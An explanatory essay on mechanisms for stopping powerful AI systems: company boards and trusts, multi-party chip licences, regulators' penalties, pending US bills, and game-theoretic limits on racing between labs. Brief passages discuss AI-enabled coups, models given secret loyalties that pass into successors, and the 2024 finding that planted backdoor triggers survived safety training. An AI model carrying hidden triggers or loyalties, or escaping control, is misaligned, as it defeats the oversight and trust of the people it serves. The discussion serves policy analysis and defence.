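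Two cases are limited evidence, and one involves an ice cream company rather than a powerful technology. In both, the guardians failed because someone else could reverse their decision, which supports a stronger veto as much as a weaker one. Fried and Reiter also accept that the OpenAI directors may have had motives other than safety.

### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any company action relating to safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests.

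Formally, this veto is stronger than the one the 2023 board had, because the committee can stop a single release without firing anyone. But the Foundation put all but one of its directors on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee and could attend the company's board meetings as an observer. Most of the company directors who approve a launch therefore also sit on the Foundation board that is supposed to check that decision, so the two boards are likely to agree.

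Jesse Fried argues in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He also says that Altman selected the current board. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. He worries more about their successors, whom nobody can name yet, because the directors of Ben & Jerry's worked quietly with Unilever for two decades before the two sides fell out. Officials in two states also supervise the Foundation.

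### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power between its founders and a trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders.

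The trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company's success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees serving in late October, with one seat empty: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. None of the four is an AI researcher, although Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had founded an AI alignment research organisation. The current trustees therefore probably have to rely heavily on Anthropic or outside experts for technical judgments.

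The trust does not hold a key to any model. Its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release that management wanted, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. That might work for a decision that takes months. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised on the trust's design, say in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that trustees get advance notice of certain important board actions. Fried and Reiter say the notice is five days for some major transactions.

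The majority that the trust elects is also not fully independent of the company's management. In April 2026 the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, including Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. If she sided with the three directors whom the trust did not choose, they would outvote the other three. The trust could remove her afterwards, but that would mean dismissing the company's president from the board.

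Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic never published how large that majority had to be. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. The threat of removal protects investors, but it also makes the trust less able to restrain the company.

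In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold their own class of shares, which carries voting rights only on a limited set of matters. If this interpretation is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it with employee support. Staff may side with their chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

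The founders' share has limits too. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days.

| Who holds the power | What they can do | Who chooses them | Who informs them | Who can overrule or remove them |
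|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Fire the chief executive and run the company | The board itself | The chief executive and staff | Nobody formally; in practice, the staff with Microsoft's help |
| OpenAI's safety committee since 2025 | Block actions relating to safety and security | The Foundation's board | Mainly the company's leaders | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect and remove most directors | The trustees, after consulting the company | Mainly the company | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
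| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of general votes | Nobody; they founded the company | Their own staff | Nobody, while at least three remain |

In every row, the key-holder gets most of its information from the company whose actions it might want to stop. Five directors might each have a 60% chance of spotting a danger when fully informed, but if management's briefing leaves the danger out, no voting rule will help them spot it.

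Even a perfect board controls only one company. Fried and Reiter warn that companies without guardians will rush to take the profitable opportunities that a guarded company gives up.

### Chips that need several signatures

Some researchers want to build shared control into the hardware, where it could bind every company that uses the same chips. In 2024 a Washington think tank proposed a chip that would run only with valid authorisation. In a typical design, a secure part of the chip checks for a licence, a digitally signed message that identifies the chip and sets how long or how much it may run. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another.

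The signature can require several parties instead of one. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key so that rebuilding it takes a chosen number of holders. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder can't tell where the right one crosses the axis. To require three holders, the designer uses a curve instead of a line. Real systems use a version with very large numbers, and newer methods let the holders sign a message without ever assembling the whole key.

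Divided control already works elsewhere. The organisation that manages the internet's address system keeps its most important signing key in secure hardware, and at least three of seven trusted volunteers must normally bring their credentials before anyone can use the key.

With expiring licences, the rule for renewal also determines how many parties it takes to stop a chip. If three of five parties must sign each renewal, three refusals stop the chip. If all five must sign, one refusal is enough, so a single mistaken or hostile party could shut down everyone who depends on the chip. A designer who wants a different rule for stopping has to add a separate stop command. A 90-day licence could leave a dangerous system running for almost three months after the parties stopped approving it, while under a one-day licence a short dispute or network failure would cause a shutdown.

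James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more flexible version in 2025. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check that a computation follows agreed rules, and several parties would have to approve any change to those rules. The United States and China could each hold a key, for example, so that neither could loosen the rules alone.

The full system does not exist yet, but many of its parts do. Phones and games consoles already block software without the right signature, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could help show which country a chip is in. The hardest unsolved problem is tampering, because a government that owns the chips can take them apart in a laboratory.

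Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches in chips in August 2025, saying they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Splitting the keys answers only part of this objection. It would prevent one government, acting alone, from switching off another's hospitals, but a hacker who found a flaw in the switch would not need the keys.

The Clipper chip suggests that buyers care who holds the parts of a divided key. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls, and kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal permission. It split each copy between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, and few private buyers wanted the chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also found a way for users to keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

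Locks on new chips would not affect the millions already sold, and a country that distrusted the scheme could make its own chips without them. A lock might count how many calculations a chip performs, but it could not easily distinguish designing a medicine from designing a poison. Any agreement that relied on such locks would still need a way to monitor computing power outside the scheme.

### A veto over military use

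*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research institutions a protected right to block military use of their work. University committees could refuse to license a system if they saw a credible risk of military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or a breach of international law. They could stop transfer and deployment but not research or publication. Funding agencies could make such a committee a condition of their grants.

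Sahoo and colleagues pay unusual attention to who holds the veto. In one example, a committee has at least two academics, one ethics or policy expert and two representatives of communities that the technology might harm. The community representatives would vote as equals rather than only advise. This makes independent judgment more likely, because they would know things about the harm that the developers might not. Sahoo and colleagues also want an appeals procedure and protection from retaliation.

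They support the idea with a toy model of competing institutions. Each chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors. Its payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr².

The first term is the funding an institution gains by being lax while its competitors hold back, the second is the prestige of behaving ethically, and the third is the cost of restraint. The default values are β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6. An institution's best reply is then 0.25 if its competitors show no restraint, and it falls as they show more, reaching zero when their average is 0.375. In equilibrium, every institution chooses γ ÷ (2κ + β) = 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15.

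When there is a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set restraint equal to the level the veto enforces. Their model therefore explains why voluntary restraint would be low, but it assumes that a veto works. It doesn't account for a university packing a committee with allies, or a customer switching to another supplier, as the Pentagon did within months of its dispute with Anthropic.

The same payoffs suggest how much institutions would resist a veto. If all had to show equal restraint, each would do best at a level of about 0.39, where its payoff would be 0.22, compared with 0.13 at equilibrium. Institutions would gain from any enforced level between 0.15 and about 0.64. Above that, they would be better off without the veto and would have reason to weaken it, even if the public wanted full restraint.

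Requiring approval from several committees could also block harmless projects. If such a project needed approval from five committees, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the project would be blocked 41% of the time.

Sahoo and colleagues' closest working precedent is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve American research on people before it begins. Such boards spread after the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Research abuses on that scale are now rare, although new laws and changed attitudes probably deserve some of the credit. The boards mainly protect people who take part in a study, and have no say over what others later do with its findings. They can refuse a study without fear of being ignored, because federal rules require their approval and a university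 that defied them could lose its research funding. By contrast, a university could abolish a veto committee that it had created on its own.

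## Outside bodies with power to block

A company cannot abolish a regulator the way a university could abolish its own veto committee. Oversight means review by a body that can see what the holder does and can punish or stop it. An overseer with legal authority can make restraint more profitable than continuing, but only if it can detect violations and its penalties are large enough.

### When a penalty deters

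Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early. If the overseer has a 25% chance of finding out and would then fine the company $300 million, the expected fine is $75 million, so the company skips the test. A fine above $400 million would deter it. In general, a penalty deters when

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the overseer detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine and G is the company's gain. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968.

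The overseer must also avoid punishing companies that comply, since arbitrary enforcement makes safety rules less effective as well as less fair. If it fines compliant companies with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G, because complying no longer removes the whole risk of a fine. An overseer that fines 50% of violators and 30% of compliant companies deters no better than one that fines 20% of violators and no compliant companies.

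Fines that work for ordinary business fail when the prize is very large. Suppose being first to AGI is worth $1 trillion to a company, and cutting safety work would raise its chance of coming first from 40% to 50%. Its expected gain is $100 billion, so with a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion to deter it. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year could not pay that. A fine of 3% of its revenue would be $1.5 billion, and the expected fine would be $375 million, less than 0.4% of the expected gain.

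If the overseer can also stop the model before the company benefits, a violator that is caught gets no gain and still pays the fine. If the gain is G, the fine is F and the chance of detection is p, breaking the rule is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, so the fine deters the company when F is above G(1 − p) ÷ p. With a 90% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter a gain of $100 billion falls from $111 billion to $11 billion. At 99%, it is about $1 billion, which the company could pay.

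The overseer has to act in time, though, because it can't recall published weights, and a company that has already used a dangerous model to build a better one may keep much of its advantage.

### What the law allows in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest power to stop a model on safety grounds. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model and require the developer to withdraw it from the market.

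| Jurisdiction | Dates | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California: SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
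| New York: RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| US federal government | No law on frontier AI safety; existing export controls | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful export violations | The Commerce Department can restrict foreign access |

A developer that ignored a European recall would face a fine under the same 3% limit, so the recall power depends partly on whether the company would rather pay than comply. The Act also applies mainly to models that developers offer in the EU, and gives the Commission less power over models that a company uses only internally. In practice, the Commission plans to focus on whether companies follow a voluntary Code of Practice, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

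California's law requires a company to publish its safety framework and fines the company for violating it. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* reports that large developers must also tell the governor's office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law lets outsiders enforce promises that used to be voluntary. But the company still writes its own framework, and even if California caught every violation, a $1 million fine would deter only violations that gain the company less than $1 million.

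California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024), the bill would have required developers to outline methods for turning off models that went awry.

New York also weakened its law before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines. The amended text from the New York State Senate instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and gives enforcement work to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

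Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends this approach by arguing that detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Disclosure can help an overseer learn what to regulate, but none of the three states' frontier AI laws lets officials stop a model after reading an alarming report.

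*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary reviews and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreign access to Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises such improvised use of government power and calls for a more stable system. Export law is also a poor safety tool because it restricts who may use a model but does nothing about an American who uses it to cause harm.

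### Four American proposals

On June 10, two days before the Fable order, Amodei asked for a federal power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test and can ground. Anthropic's accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers lawmakers several ways to do this.

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

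| Proposal | How it would stop a model | Grounds | Who would check developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency acts directly or sues in court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or one that finds a significant catastrophic risk | Independent evaluators, possibly with licences |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order for 45 days, then for 90 days at a time | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers |
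| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce asks a federal court for an order | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress bans the technology and pauses advanced development | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

FRONTIER and the October draft define catastrophe in much the same way. Both require a risk of at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. They differ most in how hard it would be to stop a model. Under the October draft, no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

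The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's June framework in important ways. In June, the company said Congress should override state laws only if federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. In October, it proposed to override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting without licensing the evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security and on AI that automates research, but thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic later said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

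The Sanders–Casar ban would spare officials from proving that each model is dangerous, but they would have to decide which systems have the precursor traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the definition would criminalise AI already in use.

None of the four had become law by early December. FRONTIER went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on a bill. Sources told Gold it was the only one with a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

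### Approval before release and the burden of proof

An overseer can require approval before every release, or let companies release models and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of damage, and a review before release would prevent 80% of it but cost society 10 units in delay for every model reviewed. If the alternative is no oversight, review is worthwhile when more than 1.25% of models are dangerous. If an overseer that acts only after release could prevent half of the damage, review is worthwhile when more than 3.3% are dangerous. When a developer publishes a model's weights, acting after release prevents almost none of the damage, so the case for requiring approval is strongest for these models.

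A bill that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would bar developers from deploying a covered model, or publishing its weights, unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. But a company making $10 million a day from a model would still gain after paying the minimum penalty, so the bill's effect would depend on whether courts imposed much more.

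FRONTIER requires no approval, and in an emergency the Secretary can act first and justify the order at a hearing afterwards. The government bears the burden of proof, but the model can stay off while the two sides argue. Under Anthropic's October draft, Commerce would have to persuade a court before blocking anything. Hashim reports that the judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on.

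The level of risk the government has to prove matters as much as who has to prove it. In the earlier example of a company risking a disaster worth 50,000, society would want to stop the system if the chance of disaster was above 0.6%. A judge who asked whether disaster was more likely than not would stop it only above 50%. The judge should instead ask whether the evidence shows that the risk is above the acceptable level. The word "imminent" in both bills is also a problem, because an AI company might build up a serious risk over months without disaster looking close on any single day.

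Anthropic's June framework offers a way around this problem by letting an agency act if a company has not completed a proper evaluation, or has given the evaluator too little time or access. Officials can prove that a report is missing much more easily than that a model might help kill thousands of people. A developer that wants to keep releasing models then has to produce evidence that they are safe.

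### Testers, inside access and whistleblowers

Evaluators have a reason to please whoever hires them. The October draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a company may still not rehire an evaluator it finds too strict. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

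An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, supports this concern. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution.

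The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of payment alone mattered. AI evaluators also have to judge risks that no instrument can measure, which makes their work harder to recheck. Anthropic's June framework suggested similar measures, including pooled funding and random assignment of highly rated evaluators. FRONTIER lets the largest developers choose their verifier, but the verifier must be licensed. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

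Good testers still need access. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let verifiers demand unredacted records and speak to a company's staff. At least every six months, they would have to send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If a verifier concluded that an imminent catastrophe was possible, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

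The access would cover models used internally as well as released ones, because an overseer that waited for a developer to apply for release might see a system too late. FRONTIER would also require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California already has a similar rule.

An employee may know about a violation that the company hides from its verifier. If whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter a gain of $100 million would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. Companies therefore have a reason to keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

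California's law protects employees who report a serious danger, but its main protections cover only those whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that someone switched off a safeguard might therefore have less protection. The June framework would extend protection to all employees and contractors, require anonymous internal channels and ban contracts that restrict such reports. FRONTIER would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, though Trahan's summary lists no protection against retaliation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups called whistleblower protection important but left it out of its minimum demands (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

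An employee with $10 million in company shares could lose much of that if their report stopped a major release, so protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade them to speak up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At that rate, a $1 million fine would bring a reward of at most $300,000, so small fines also give employees less reason to speak up.

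### Capture, slow regulators and foreign rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its leading companies, gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Amodei's proposals would cause regulatory capture. He says large companies can afford mandatory tests and compliance staff that a ten-person start-up cannot, and that rules against open models would push smaller businesses into buying from companies like Anthropic.

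The size thresholds in the proposals address part of this objection. Anthropic's framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. FRONTIER applies outside verification only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A ten-person start-up would fall far below these limits. Miller's objection is stronger for a company just under a threshold, which would face a large new cost as it grew. It is also stronger for developers of powerful open models, who can't promise to withdraw a model after release.

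Established companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. Self-certified evaluators, for example, would cost Anthropic less than licensed ones and would reveal less to the public. Lawmakers can guard against both forms of capture by exempting small companies and having the government, rather than the large companies, choose or license the evaluators.

Aviation, which Amodei uses as a comparison, shows the risk of relying on the regulated company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. The case shows the value of having more than one overseer able to stop a product, though it doesn't show that delegation always fails, since air travel is still extremely safe.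 FRONTIER would make the Secretary's order the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, and would stop states from adding their own rules on disclosure and auditing.

A second common objection is that regulators know too little and act too slowly. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to control. For example, if FRONTIER became law on January 1, 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due around the end of June. If Commerce licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would have until the middle of 2028 to hire one. Hashim notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027.

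Congress could shorten those periods, and emergency orders would not have to wait for a verifier's first report. Congress could also let an agency update the rules as it learned more. Under the October draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so every correction would need another act of Congress. Letting an agency write rules makes oversight faster but gives officials more room to favour some companies over others.

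Critics also warn that blocking American models would help foreign rivals. This objection has the same weakness as the argument against a company pausing alone, since the result depends on how careful the rival is and how it responds. A national rule, unlike a single company's pause, also slows domestic competitors. FRONTIER would apply to foreign developers that do business in the United States, and the EU already regulates American models sold in Europe. Neither can stop a foreign government from using a model at home, or easily punish a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no offices or assets within reach.

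### Who restrains the overseer

Barry Weingast wrote in 1995 that a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Similarly, an overseer needs enough authority to stop a powerful AI company, but it may use that same authority to punish critics, favour friends or keep the best systems for itself.

This fear may explain why Anthropic's October draft was so restrictive. Within the same year, the government had blacklisted the company and ordered it to cut off its newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. An overseer can promise to be fair, but the next official may not keep that promise, just as a company may not keep its promise to be careful.

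In later work, Weingast explained why citizens often fail to resist abuses of power. Suppose a ruler can take 30 from one of two groups unless both resist, and resisting costs each group 5. The group that isn't targeted would be protecting someone else's property, so it gains by resisting only if this lowers its own chance of becoming the next victim by more than one in six. Both groups also need to agree on what counts as an abuse. A constitution can help by making this clear in advance, so that each group expects the other to resist.

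AI companies may be especially bad at this kind of cooperation because they compete with each other. When a government punishes one developer, the others can win that developer's customers, as they did when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. In June, Anthropic proposed a written rule that the government must treat equally capable models alike. Such a rule would make unequal treatment easier to recognise, but courts would still have to be willing to enforce it.

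FRONTIER limits the overseer in several ways. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Orders expire, the company can appeal to federal courts in Washington, and Congress receives a copy. A Secretary who wanted to suspend a model for a year would need to make new findings and defend them. These rules slow the overseer somewhat, but they also strengthen the deterrent by lowering q, the chance that a compliant company gets punished.

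The bill is much less useful against misuse by the government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the Secretary who would issue the orders serves the same president who commands the military. A body that can only block other people's systems can't use AI to seize power directly, but it could help a president who already had powerful AI by denying it to everyone else.

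### AI-enabled seizures of power

In Weingast's model, citizens can resist because a ruler needs people to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. In the past, leaders who seized power usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could replace the people most likely to refuse.

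Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each of whom has an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 59%, and if they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real officers influence each other, so 12% may be too low if most expect the coup to succeed, and too high if a few refusals would encourage others.

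Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of government could openly deploy military systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone who controlled an AI company's training could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might then build into their successors. A small group could also get exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The danger comes from company leaders as well as governments, so an overseer that moved control from a company to the state could reduce the threat from company leaders while increasing the threat from the government.

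No one has carried out a coup this way, and the argument depends on future systems being able to replace large numbers of soldiers and officials. There is better evidence that a model could hide a secret instruction. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers planted that behaviour deliberately, and it was much simpler than loyalty to a person, but the result suggests that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and still have a secret instruction.

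Overseers would therefore need access to the training process as well as to the finished model. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against using AI to help with a coup, and giving several parts of government access to powerful systems, so that a president could not stop Congress and the courts from using them. In a 2025 paper on law-following AI, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders, as a conscientious official would. This would preserve some of the protection that human refusal now provides, but whoever controls training could remove it.

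Amodei wants courts or a legal review panel to have an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, or wants the weapons themselves to respond to legitimate legal authority. He would also ban the domestic use of these weapons and give anyone facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. A judge with an off switch could stop an illegal operation without waiting for the executive to obey an order. But an enemy might try to hack the switch, and the judge would have to find out about the operation in time.

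Federal policy has moved towards letting fewer outsiders disable the government's AI systems. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued in June 2026, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially change it without government knowledge and approval. Just Security contrasts this with the Fable order a week later, when the United States cut off allies that relied on an American model. The passage Just Security quotes from the memorandum mentions companies and adversaries, but not courts or Congress. Lawmakers could therefore remove companies' veto over the military and still give one to judges.

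Congress could also use the method that Parliament used with William III, and fund the government's largest AI systems for only six months or a year at a time. A president who misused them would then have to ask Congress for the money to keep them running. Congress would have much less leverage once the government had AI that could raise money or run its own facilities without help, so it would have to set the terms before it funded such a system.

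## Agreements between rivals

A government can't recall a model that another government uses at home, so a limit that covers both countries works only if both prefer to keep it. Rival companies are in the same position when no law sets their pace. Rivals of either kind may still keep to a limit if each can see what the other is doing and respond, because a side that exceeds the limit may lead the other to do the same later.

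### Two firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when this is enough to slow an AI race without government help. Their model has two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing), whereas firms in one-shot race models choose only once. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Pacing means staying at that threshold as it advances.

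There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it may grow with that distance.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

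α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's capability lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger.

Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, which is the lower of the model's two cutoffs. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses more, because only its own capability grows more slowly. Its growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is the upper cutoff.

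Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate at which racing from the threshold would be as bad as it is under the actual risk. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
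| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing | A leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing |

The middle range works like a stag hunt. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead, with a capability of 0.2 against its rival's 0.1. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its current profits. If it slows to the pace of safety while its rival races, the rival soon catches up. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing, but about 0.370 if the rival slows to that pace too.

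Slowing down lowers this leader's payoff by 1.5% if it does so alone, but raises it by about 7% if its rival joins in. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to join.

Two rival firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. In the middle range, this threat is believable because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too. Below the lower cutoff, no threat works because the punishment is for both firms to race, which they want anyway.

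Faster safety research makes pacing easier by lowering both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 90% of racing speed, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would give up little by waiting for safety research. Patience also makes pacing easier when the risk rises during a race, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later years.

The result is less encouraging about moderate dangers. Firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that leaves them below the lower cutoff may still be intolerable to everyone else. Even firms willing to pace will race if they start so far above the threshold that safety would take too long to catch up. Nobody has a measure of how far current AI is from such a threshold, and a third developer that ignored the arrangement could create the danger by itself.

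### Hidden models

Developers can watch each other's released models, but they use their best systems internally first. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it never catches up.

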